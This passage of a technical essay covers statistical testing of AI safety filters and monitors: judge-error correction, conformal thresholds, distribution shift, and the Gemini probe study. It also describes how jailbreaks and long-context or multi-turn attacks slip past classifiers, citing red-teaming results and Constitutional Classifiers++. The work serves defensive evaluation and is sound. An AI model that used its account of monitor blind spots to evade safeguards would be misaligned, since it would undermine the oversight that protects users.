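A judge can label 299,000 items at a price most teams can afford, but its errors may outnumber the violations. If 0.1% of items are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of what it flags is harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms.

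Prediction-powered inference handles the judge's errors differently. The team measures disagreement on many items using the judge's labels, then uses a small expert-labelled sample to estimate how far off that figure is. Let $O$ be 1 when the filter and the judge differ on an item and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the same for the filter and the expert. With $N$ items that only the judge has labelled and $m$ others that both have, the estimate is

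$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} O_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(O_j - D_j).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that estimates of this form are unbiased for any sample sizes. Unlike the simpler correction for a judge's error rate, they don't require the judge's errors to be independent of the filter's, but both samples must be random draws from the same traffic.

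Suppose the filter and the judge differ on 5.2% of 100,000 items. Experts label another 2,000, and the judge is wrong on 20 of them. On 12 of those, the filter matched the experts, so the judge recorded a disagreement that wasn't real. On the other 8, the filter made the same mistake as the judge, so a real disagreement was missed. Subtracting $(12-8)/2{,}000$, or 0.2 percentage points, gives an estimated true disagreement of 5.0%. Its 95% margin is about ±0.46 points, while the 2,000 expert labels alone would give ±0.96. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 8,600 expert labels.

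In that example, the judge errs less often than the filter. With only two possible verdicts, $O_j$ and $D_j$ differ exactly when the judge and the expert do. The uncertainty in the correction therefore grows with the judge's error rate, while the uncertainty in an experts-only estimate grows with the filter's disagreement rate. Roughly, the method helps only if the judge disagrees with the experts less often than the filter does. If the filter disagrees with them on 1% of items and the judge on 4%, the margin is about ±0.87 points with the judge and ±0.44 without it, so the team would do better to use the expert labels alone.

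If the experts find no judge errors in their 2,000 items, the usual formula gives the correction zero uncertainty, but the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.15% of items. If only 0.1% of items on the platform are violations, the judge could have missed all of them. In such cases the team should use an exact binomial bound instead.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

So far, the team has measured the miss rate at a fixed threshold. With conformal methods, the team instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and uses a labelled calibration sample to set the threshold.

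These methods assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally likely. Suppose the team has 299 calibration violations, sets the threshold at the third-lowest of their filter scores, and blocks everything that scores at least that high. The filter then misses a new violation only if that violation is among the three lowest-scoring of the 300. By exchangeability, the new violation is equally likely to have any of the 300 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest three is 3/300, or 1%.

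This is conformal risk control. In general, if a threshold would miss $k$ of $n$ calibration violations, the team may use it for a target miss rate $\epsilon$ whenever

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

With 299 violations and a 1% target, this rule allows two calibration misses, while the binomial bound allowed none, because the 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the team might have drawn. For about 42% of those samples, the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 1%. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target has to set it at the lowest calibration score, so that the filter misses none of the 299. A team that calibrates once and then releases the filter should generally want this stricter version.

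Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both versions on monitors that raise an alarm while a language model is still writing. Both versions kept false alarms within the set limit. The stricter version caught fewer faulty solutions to mathematics problems, as expected with a more cautious threshold.

Controlling one kind of error doesn't control the other. In the same experiments, two monitors kept false alarms within the limit, but the one trained for its task caught nearly all unsafe outputs in one dataset, while a general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80% in another. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used conformal calibration to limit false blocks in email screening. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false-block rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised its miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. The language models tested produced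 only 10 or 11 different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

Exchangeability fails whenever the order of the items carries information. It fails when a phishing campaign begins after calibration, or when an attacker keeps rewording a message until it passes. It also fails when the calibration sample is drawn mostly from high-scoring items, unless the team reweights them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset exceeded the target error rate on 14 of 16 transfers to another. In all of these transfers, the model's error rate on the new data was already above the target, which made the test hard.

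### Guarantees as a share of all items

Some conformal guarantees limit false passes as a share of all items, which is a weak guarantee when violations are rare. *CORA* limits how often an agent's next proposed action is both harmful and allowed to run, using 1% as an example limit. If only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a filter that approves everything meets the 1% limit.

The same issue affects the result in Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. They study whom to treat, for instance with a drug, when the treatment may leave some people worse off. In the simplest version of their method, adapted to a filter, the team takes $n$ labelled items and counts the violations that look at least as safe as the new item. It then computes

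$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such violations}}{n+1}$$

and passes the new item only if $p \le \alpha$. The chance that the next item is a violation and the filter passes it is then at most $\alpha$, whatever the quality of the filter's scores.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss rate of 5% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.005\%$. Since $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the team needs at least 19,999 labelled items before the filter can pass anything. With 99,999, about 100 of them violations, the filter can pass a new item if at most four violations look at least as safe as that item. For a filter with a single score, this rule gives the same threshold as conformal risk control.

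Jin and Egami's full method is more useful when nobody can observe what the authority would have done. They count a person as harmed if treatment leads to a worse outcome than no treatment would have, although no one experiences both. A team replacing manual approval of an agent's actions has a similar problem, because each session runs under either the filter or a person. The team could assign sessions to one or the other at random and record which ones end in damage. The method counts every filtered session that ends badly and every manual session that ends well as possible harm, because in either case the filter might do worse than a person. For each type of session, it calibrates on whichever group gives the tighter limit. The team could then choose which sessions to hand over to the filter while keeping the chance that the next session is both handed over and ends worse than it would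 have under manual approval to at most $\alpha$. This is again a share of all sessions, so the risk among those handed over can be higher. Jin and Egami tested the method on a chatbot intervention against conspiracy beliefs, not on agents.

### Deciding only when agreement is likely

A filter that can escalate doesn't have to match the authority everywhere, because it can decide only the items on which agreement is likely and escalate the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) developed this approach for language-model judges that choose the better of two answers. The approach guarantees that the judge agrees with the majority of people on at least a chosen share, such as 90%, of the items it decides.

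To set the confidence threshold, Jung and colleagues start with only the items on which the judge is most confident, and compute an exact binomial upper bound on its disagreement with people. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold a little and test again. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. Every test uses the same data, but the fixed order and the stopping rule keep the overall chance of error at the chosen level. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence. If the judge decides 100 calibration items at some threshold, that threshold passes with 5 disagreements and fails with 6.

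They also improved the confidence scores. Asking a model how confident it was, or using the probability it gave its answer, produced scores that were much too high. So they prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices to simulate that person, and used the agreement among the answers as its confidence. If a small, cheap judge wasn't confident enough, a larger one took over. If no judge was confident enough, the system left the item undecided.

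With 500 calibration labels and a 90% target on comparisons of summaries, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, as the theory predicts. It decided 55.7% of the items. When Jung and colleagues instead chose GPT-4's threshold from its raw disagreement rate in the calibration data, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of splits. A threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration data will often miss it on new data. On a set of chatbot conversations, people agreed with each other less often on the items the system left undecided (82%) than on those it decided (90%), which suggests that the undecided items were harder.

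Kotte derives a minimum for how much such a system must escalate. If a filter disagrees with the authority on a share $\mu$ of all items and the target is $\alpha$, it has to escalate at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. A filter with 4% disagreement and a 1% target must escalate at least 3%, and it can manage with so few only if every escalated item is one it would have got wrong.

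When violations are rare, the team should limit the share of violations among the items that the filter passes, and set the limit well below the base rate. Overall agreement is the wrong target because a filter that passes everything would meet it. Showing that the share of violations among passed items is under 0.005% requires about 60,000 labelled items that the filter passed, with no violations among them.

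### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million, but at a billion queries a day that failure would occur about a thousand times daily. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment traffic lose resolution for sufficiently rare events. Searching deliberately for bad cases can find them, but doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

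In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the rates of rare failures by extrapolation. They measure the probability $p$ that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This distinguishes a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, although both would probably pass an ordinary test. They convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to predict how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

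The line means that $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has $p = 0.01\%$ and the worst of 1,000 has $p = 0.1\%$. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have $p \approx 0.6\%$ and the worst of 100,000 will have $p \approx 2\%$.

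Jones and colleagues tested this on queries a language model wrote to ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, so they can't serve as upper bounds. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. They also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt.

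Measuring small probabilities directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by altering the model's activations so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely it was under the original model, much as Pinterest weights its sampled posts. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They found that even a harmless rewording of a query can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They therefore also extrapolated to predict the risk on unseen queries.

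These methods forecast a language model's behaviour, not a filter's misses. A team could apply them to the model and filter together by counting an answer as a failure only if it is harmful and the filter passes it. This doesn't work directly for a filter that screens users' messages, because a message normally gets the same score every time, so $p$ is either 0 or 1. The team could instead extrapolate from the lowest-scoring violations in its test set to estimate how many others would score below the threshold. Jones and colleagues didn't test this approach. It would fail for a violation in a language missing from the filter's training data, because that violation might score near zero even if every violation in the test set scored above 0.8.

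## Testing agreement on new kinds of input

A fidelity figure measures a filter on one distribution of items, so it can change when the traffic changes, even if the filter does not. Suppose a filter disagrees with the authority on 0.4% of short messages and 10.4% of long ones. On a test set that is 99% short messages, the disagreement rate is 0.5%. If a new feature lets users paste whole documents, and long messages grow to 20% of traffic, the rate rises to 2.4%.

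### Two bounds on disagreement in use

A team that knows only the 0.5% can still limit how bad things might get, provided it can say how far the traffic has moved. Let $P$ be the test distribution, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $D$ the set of items on which filter and authority disagree. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of items. $D$ is one such set, so

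$$Q(D) \le P(D) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The other bound assumes that no item is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in the test. Adding up over the items in $D$ gives

$$Q(D) = \sum_{x \in D} Q(x) \le \sum_{x \in D} B\,P(x) = B\,P(D).$$

In the example, the share of long messages rises from 1% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 19 percentage points and $B$ is 20, so the first bound is 19.5% and the second is 20 × 0.5% = 10%. Both are far above the true 2.4%, but the team cannot rule out 10% from what it knows. A filter that disagreed on half of the long messages and none of the short ones would also disagree on 0.5% of the test messages, and on exactly 10% of messages in use.

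The team rarely knows either quantity, but it can train a classifier to tell test items from live ones. If that classifier is right on a share $a$ of an equal mix, the total variation distance is at least $2a-1$. Because this is only a lower bound, the team can use it to show that the traffic has moved a lot, but not that it has moved only a little.

Neither bound helps with inputs that are absent from the test. Suppose 3% of live messages are in Welsh and the test set had none. The Welsh share has risen from zero, so no finite $B$ exists. The first bound adds at least three percentage points, as if the filter were wrong about every Welsh message. To bound the miss rate, the team has to apply the bounds to violations alone. If a quarter of live violations take a form absent from the test, the bound on the miss rate is at least 25%, however well the filter did on the others.

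The team needs neither bound if it measures each kind of input separately. It can multiply each kind's disagreement rate by that kind's share of live traffic and add the results, which gives the correct 2.4% in the example. This works as long as the filter behaves the same way within each kind, so most of the effort should go into finding and testing the kinds that differ.

### The Gemini probe study

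The differences can be very large. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. They set each probe's threshold on a separate validation set of short prompts.

The test sets differed from both. Ordinary traffic in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, while in the test set it was all coding. Multi-turn attacks began innocently and gradually became malicious. For the long-context tests, the team added whole code repositories to requests, making prompts of up to about a million tokens, and placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

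The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ and $w$ is a list of learned weights. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and tokens of ordinary code score −1. On its own, the request averages 5. With 899,900 tokens of code around it, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for code alone.

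An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights must add up to 1. If each token of the request gets 148 times the weight of a code token, the request has 94% of the total weight when there are 900 tokens of code, and 1.6% when there are 899,900. Using the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but then any one of a million tokens can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, the redesigned probe that the team selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

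| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
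| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe and the redesigned one perform almost equally on short attacks, so a test on short prompts would not have shown that one of them was almost useless on long prompts. The 3.0% miss rate is fairly uncertain. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the long-context attack set, but the percentages fit 231 prompts, which would mean 7 misses and a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%.

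The weighted error also hides the problem. The published totals match

$$E = \frac{50\,\bar f_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\bar m + 2\,\bar f_{\text{security}}}{57},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average miss rate over the attack sets, and the other two terms are average false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic and on harmless security questions. Since there are five sets of attacks, missing every long-context attack adds only 1.75 percentage points to $E$. The attention probe could therefore miss 88% of them and still score slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%. A team that selects a filter by one weighted figure should also set a maximum miss rate for each kind of input.

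The redesign did much less for multi-turn attacks. The probe still missed 26.3% of them, about twice as many as Flash. A probe that used the highest token score missed 2.7%, but it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The harm in a multi-turn attack may lie in how the requests build on one another, which a ten-token window can't capture. More multi-turn training data might help, because there were only 41 such attacks.

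Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's main weakness without a new design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. A company that trains one probe a year can probably afford this, but the expense is a bigger obstacle to trying thousands of designs, as this team did with an automated search.

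The cascade sends Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts that score between a lower and an upper threshold. That share is about 8% in the main result but about 3% in an appendix for the same setting. The cascade's advantage over the probe or Flash alone is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap at most settings. Much of the uncertainty comes from how the team trained each probe. They used 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on the validation set, and another 100 could have produced a noticeably better or worse one. The team also used the test data to find the best point on the cascade's cost curve, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

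A cascade protects against new kinds of input only if the probe gives them uncertain scores. If the averaging in a linear probe gives a long attack the same score as harmless code, that score falls below the lower threshold and the cascade never sends the attack to Flash.

### Estimating disagreement without new labels

Reference verdicts are expensive, so it would be very useful to estimate disagreement from unlabelled live traffic, which is plentiful. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that often works for image classifiers. It uses the agreement between pairs of models, which can be measured without labels.

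A team would train several filters for the same job and measure how often each pair agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones. It would then fit a straight line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on old}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Baek and colleagues found that when the pairs lie close to a line, the accuracy of individual models follows nearly the same line. If the labels are the authority's verdicts, accuracy here means fidelity. Suppose pairs that agree on 97% of old inputs agree on 93% of new ones, and pairs at 99% fall to 96%. The line then has $a \approx 0.62$ and $b \approx 0.31$. A filter that matches the authority on 98% of old inputs should match it on about 94.3% of new ones.

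On eight datasets where the line fitted well, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. The average error was about 5 points on two datasets where the line fitted badly, one of wildlife camera photographs and one of cancer tissue images. A bad fit can be seen without labels, which gives some warning that the predictions may be unreliable. The set of models can be checkpoints from a single training run, though the results are slightly worse.

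*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to large pretrained models, which developers use to build many filters. However, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that the pattern doesn't hold under every shift. In one counterexample it describes, researchers divided images by how blue they were, changing the balance of rare and common features so that agreement should no longer track accuracy. Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for models such as logistic regression. A mean linear probe is essentially a logistic regression on averaged activations, so the method may well fail for it.

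Safety filters pose two more problems. First, an error of two percentage points is acceptable when accuracy is 80%, but it is four times as large as a disagreement rate of 0.5%. Second, filters that miss the same attacks agree with each other, and this agreement can be mistaken for excellent performance. For example, two mean linear probes that each miss 99% of long-context attacks must agree on at least 98% of them.

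Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper bound instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the filter on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy between filter $F$ and critic $C$ is

$$\Delta(F,C) = Q(F \neq C) - P(F \neq C).$$

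The filter's disagreement with the authority on new inputs is exactly its disagreement on old inputs plus $\Delta(F,A)$. Nobody can compute $\Delta(F,A)$ without new labels. But if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the authority's, then

$$Q(F \neq A) \le P(F \neq A) + \Delta(F,C).$$

The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make the discrepancy large, while the authority's verdicts don't depend on the filter. It is still an assumption, and Rosenfeld and Garg stress that no method can bound error under distribution shift without making one.

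Suppose the filter disagrees with the authority on 0.5% of old items, and the critic disagrees with the filter on 0.3% of old items and 6.3% of new ones. The bound is 0.5% + (6.3% − 0.3%) = 6.5%, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 items of each kind and 99% confidence, that allowance is 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 11.5 million items of each kind.

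In tests on 11 image datasets, the version of the bound based on the classifier's output scores held in 98.9% of cases with ordinary training. Four earlier estimators, not including the one by Baek and colleagues, predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30% of cases, and they underestimated it most when the shift was large. The bound was more cautious but less accurate, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the estimators. It also held in only 75% of cases when training had deliberately made old and new inputs look alike to the model, because the critic then had few differences to exploit.

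These methods are good for deciding what to label. If a critic finds far more room for disagreement in one language than in another, the team should label that language first. But the methods can't replace labeling. If the filter agrees with the authority on all 299 items chosen at random from the new slice, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 1% of the slice, without assuming anything about how it differs from the old data.

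### When the policy changes and the inputs don't

A policy change can immediately make a filter wrong on the same traffic it was tested on. Neither bound reflects this, because the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is zero. The label-free methods also miss it, because existing filters still agree with each other as often as before.

A filter that doesn't read the policy gives the same verdicts after the policy changes. Let $d$ be its disagreement with the old policy and $c$ the share of items whose correct verdict has changed. With only two possible verdicts, its disagreement with the new policy is between $|c-d|$ and $c+d$. If $d$ is 0.5% and $c$ is 3%, the filter disagrees with the new policy on 2.5% to 3.5% of items. The team can find $c$ by running the authority on the old test set again under the new rules.

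A filter that receives the policy along with each item might adapt to a changed policy without retraining, but it might also ignore the policy and rely on what it learned in training. Evaluators can check this with matched pairs, in which the item stays the same but the rule changes enough to change the correct verdict. A filter that ignores the rule gives the same verdict both times, so it always gets one of the two wrong.

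Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built such a test for images. It has 2,000 items made from 265 images and 28 policies, and 262 of the images are allowed under at least one policy and blocked under another. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity that a family-safety policy blocks. To get consistent reference verdicts, they had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and kept the majority answer. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. In a blind check, people following the same policies agreed with 88% to 90% of the verdicts.

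The Policy Shift Score counts a pair as correct only if the filter gets both verdicts right, and averages over groups of pairs with the same image and type of risk. The paper also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of violations caught. On a balanced test, a filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 67% and a Policy Shift Score of zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing image guard model, had similar results, with an F1 of 59.2% and a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. Gemini 3 Flash had a Policy Shift Score of 50.6%, and the paper's own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, had 72.1%.

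The team trained its model partly on matched pairs. If $s^+$ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image and $s^-$ its score under the policy that allows it, training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

which is zero only when the blocking policy gets the higher score by at least a margin $m$. Without this term, the same extra training produced an average F1 of 59.2% instead of 76.9%.

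But even this model's accuracy fell from 86.3% on policies like those in its training data to 69.9% on 12 policies held out from training, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% on those 12. A filter that reads the policy therefore needs a test on rules written after its training, because the next policy change will also come after it.

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) tests each direction of change separately. Its test has four cases, based on whether an item is safe or unsafe by default and whether it is safe or unsafe under the supplied rules, with 500 items for each case. The table compares the paper's 8-billion-parameter model, in the mode that reasons through each rule, with a general-purpose model of the same size.

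| Default verdict → verdict under supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

The 74% average is only modestly impressive, because a model that gave the default verdict every time would average 50%. SingGuard improved only in the two cases where the right answer is "unsafe", and did slightly worse in the other two, so some of the gain may come from blocking more often. It also failed to enforce 43% of new restrictions on content that used to be allowed. A platform that has just banned something needs to know this failure rate, which the average doesn't show.

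### Choosing test slices

To reveal such failures, a test needs separate slices of input, each large enough to bound the disagreement rate within it. Most of the likely changes in input fall along five dimensions.

| Dimension | How to divide it | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Powers of ten, up to the longest input the filter accepts | Harmful text at the start, middle and end |
| Language | Each language in use or planned, plus mixtures | Text by native writers as well as translations |
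| Turn count | One, a few, many | Harm that emerges late, and harmless conversations that look similar |
| Topic | Each area of harm and its harmless neighbours | Security coursework, medical questions, news |
| Policy clause | Each prohibition and each exception | Matched pairs on either side of the rule |

The team should start with logs of everything the filter receives, including what it lets through, and add the kinds of input the product will accept next, such as longer documents or requests from a new market. They should divide these inputs finely enough to separate those the filter handles differently. A single "multilingual" category, for example, would be too broad. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-8B in its lenient setting caught 75% of harmful requests in one multilingual dataset and 35% in another.

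Testing every combination is impractical, because four lengths, ten languages, three turn counts, eight topics and twenty clauses make 19,200 combinations. At 299 violations each, the team would need 5.7 million violations. If the team tests each dimension separately, it has only 45 slices to cover. One violation can count towards one slice in each dimension, so about 6,000 well-chosen violations can put at least 299 in every slice. The team can then add the few combinations that seem most likely to cause trouble, such as long conversations in a rare language.

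To be 95% confident that all 45 bounds hold at once, the team has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, as it would among several versions of a prompt. The team then needs 677 violations without a miss in each slice, instead of 299.

Many slices will have too few real violations, so the team will have to construct more by translating or lengthening existing ones. It should get a new reference verdict for each, because the change can alter the correct answer. Bai and colleagues rechecked every translated training example because translation can weaken harmful intent. The team should also report results for constructed and real items separately.

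At least one whole slice is worth keeping out of both training and threshold-setting, as Kramár and colleagues did with long prompts. The filter's performance on that slice gives some idea of how it will handle a kind of input nobody thought of. If the filter does badly, the team can add the slice to the training data but will then need a different one for the next test.

Finally, the filter should escalate any kind of input that the team hasn't tested. Length, turn count and usually language are easy to check automatically, so a filter tested on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens can send anything longer to the authority. The team can estimate from its logs how much extra work this will create. New topics are harder to recognise, and one may go unnoticed until a drift alarm or a user's complaint reveals it.

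## Testing agreement when someone searches for the filter's errors

A low disagreement rate doesn't protect a filter from someone who looks for its mistakes. Random sampling bounds how often the filter and the authority disagree, but an attacker needs only one input on which they do.

### Average and worst-case disagreement

Suppose filter and authority disagree on a share $q$ of inputs, and an attacker tries $n$ inputs at random. The chance of finding at least one disagreement is

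$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If the filter and the policy disagree on 1 input in 10,000, then 100 attempts have a 1% chance of finding at least one disagreement, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance, and 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance.

The real odds are usually worse for the filter, because attackers send things that the authority would block rather than a sample of ordinary traffic. If the authority would block 0.1% of ordinary traffic, and the filter wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 items but makes no other errors, then it misses 10% of violations. An attacker who submits random violations then needs about ten attempts on average to get one through.

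Larger tests can remedy this, but they require many more violations. If an attacker tries 10,000 random violations, the filter needs a miss rate below about 1 in 195,000 to keep the chance that any get through down to 5%. Showing that takes about 584,000 test violations without a miss, or 58 for every attempt the attacker makes.

Directed search is also much faster than random search. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, so trying them in random order takes about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are always enough. An attacker gets similar hints from seeing which messages a filter blocked, and better ones from seeing its scores.

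Experience also helps an attacker find errors. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the safeguards of several AI models against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past those safeguards. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) designed another 500 from the same techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random jailbreaks and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

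An attacker who has found a false pass can send it repeatedly until someone fixes the filter. The earlier bound for changed traffic, $Q(D) \le B\,P(D)$, doesn't limit the disagreement rate in this case. If the traffic consists entirely of disagreements, they are at least 10,000 times as common as in the test, so the bound is 100%.

### Errors close to most inputs

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for an explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial problem where they could calculate everything. Each input was a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify which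 sphere the point was on.

A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a search that started from a correctly classified point and moved along the sphere did find errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The theorem in the paper explains why errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong and $n$ the number of dimensions. Among all error sets of that size, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a tiny cap comes close to most points. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

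$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away on average. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 10 million raises that limit only to 0.23.

Sampling can miss such errors completely. A simpler network, trained on a million points, also made no errors on 20 million sampled points. Gilmer and colleagues used the network's formula to estimate its error rate at 1 in 100 billion or less. Even so, most of the 500 coefficients that determined its boundary were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, and a search could find errors.

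The result depends heavily on the spheres, though. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covered 1% of images but was 6.59 away on average. A real network with 0.7% error had its nearest errors at 1.3, so the geometry of digits doesn't force errors to be that close. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for any shape of boundary between the classes, but requires each class to take up enough of the space. The spheres theorem also doesn't apply to a model that makes no errors. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies them nearly perfectly with a modest amount of data.

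Distance between inputs is also a poor way to describe attacks on a content filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, that real attacks on image classifiers, such as stickers on a stop sign, go far beyond small numerical changes. Someone attacking a text filter can rewrite the whole message, as long as it still gets the harmful answer. Certified robustness is a proof that no small change to an input alters the filter's verdict, so it covers only part of the threat.

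### Constitutional Classifiers++

Neither sampling nor geometry shows how well a filter will withstand attacks, so developers pay people to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Anthropic's filter for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports the results of attacks on it.

The older system used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's reply. Attackers could exploit this because some exchanges look harmful only when the two are read together. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, with the request as context. This cost about 50% more to run than the older system. A two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, then reduced the cost by a factor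 of 5.4. More than half of that saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. In the experiments that led to this design, the probe read every layer of the guarded model and was trained to match soft labels, which are scores from a larger classifier made from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic training data worked about as well.

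Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If training treated all tokens equally, it would penalise the probe for scoring the innocent start of a harmful exchange as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, then weight the training error there by

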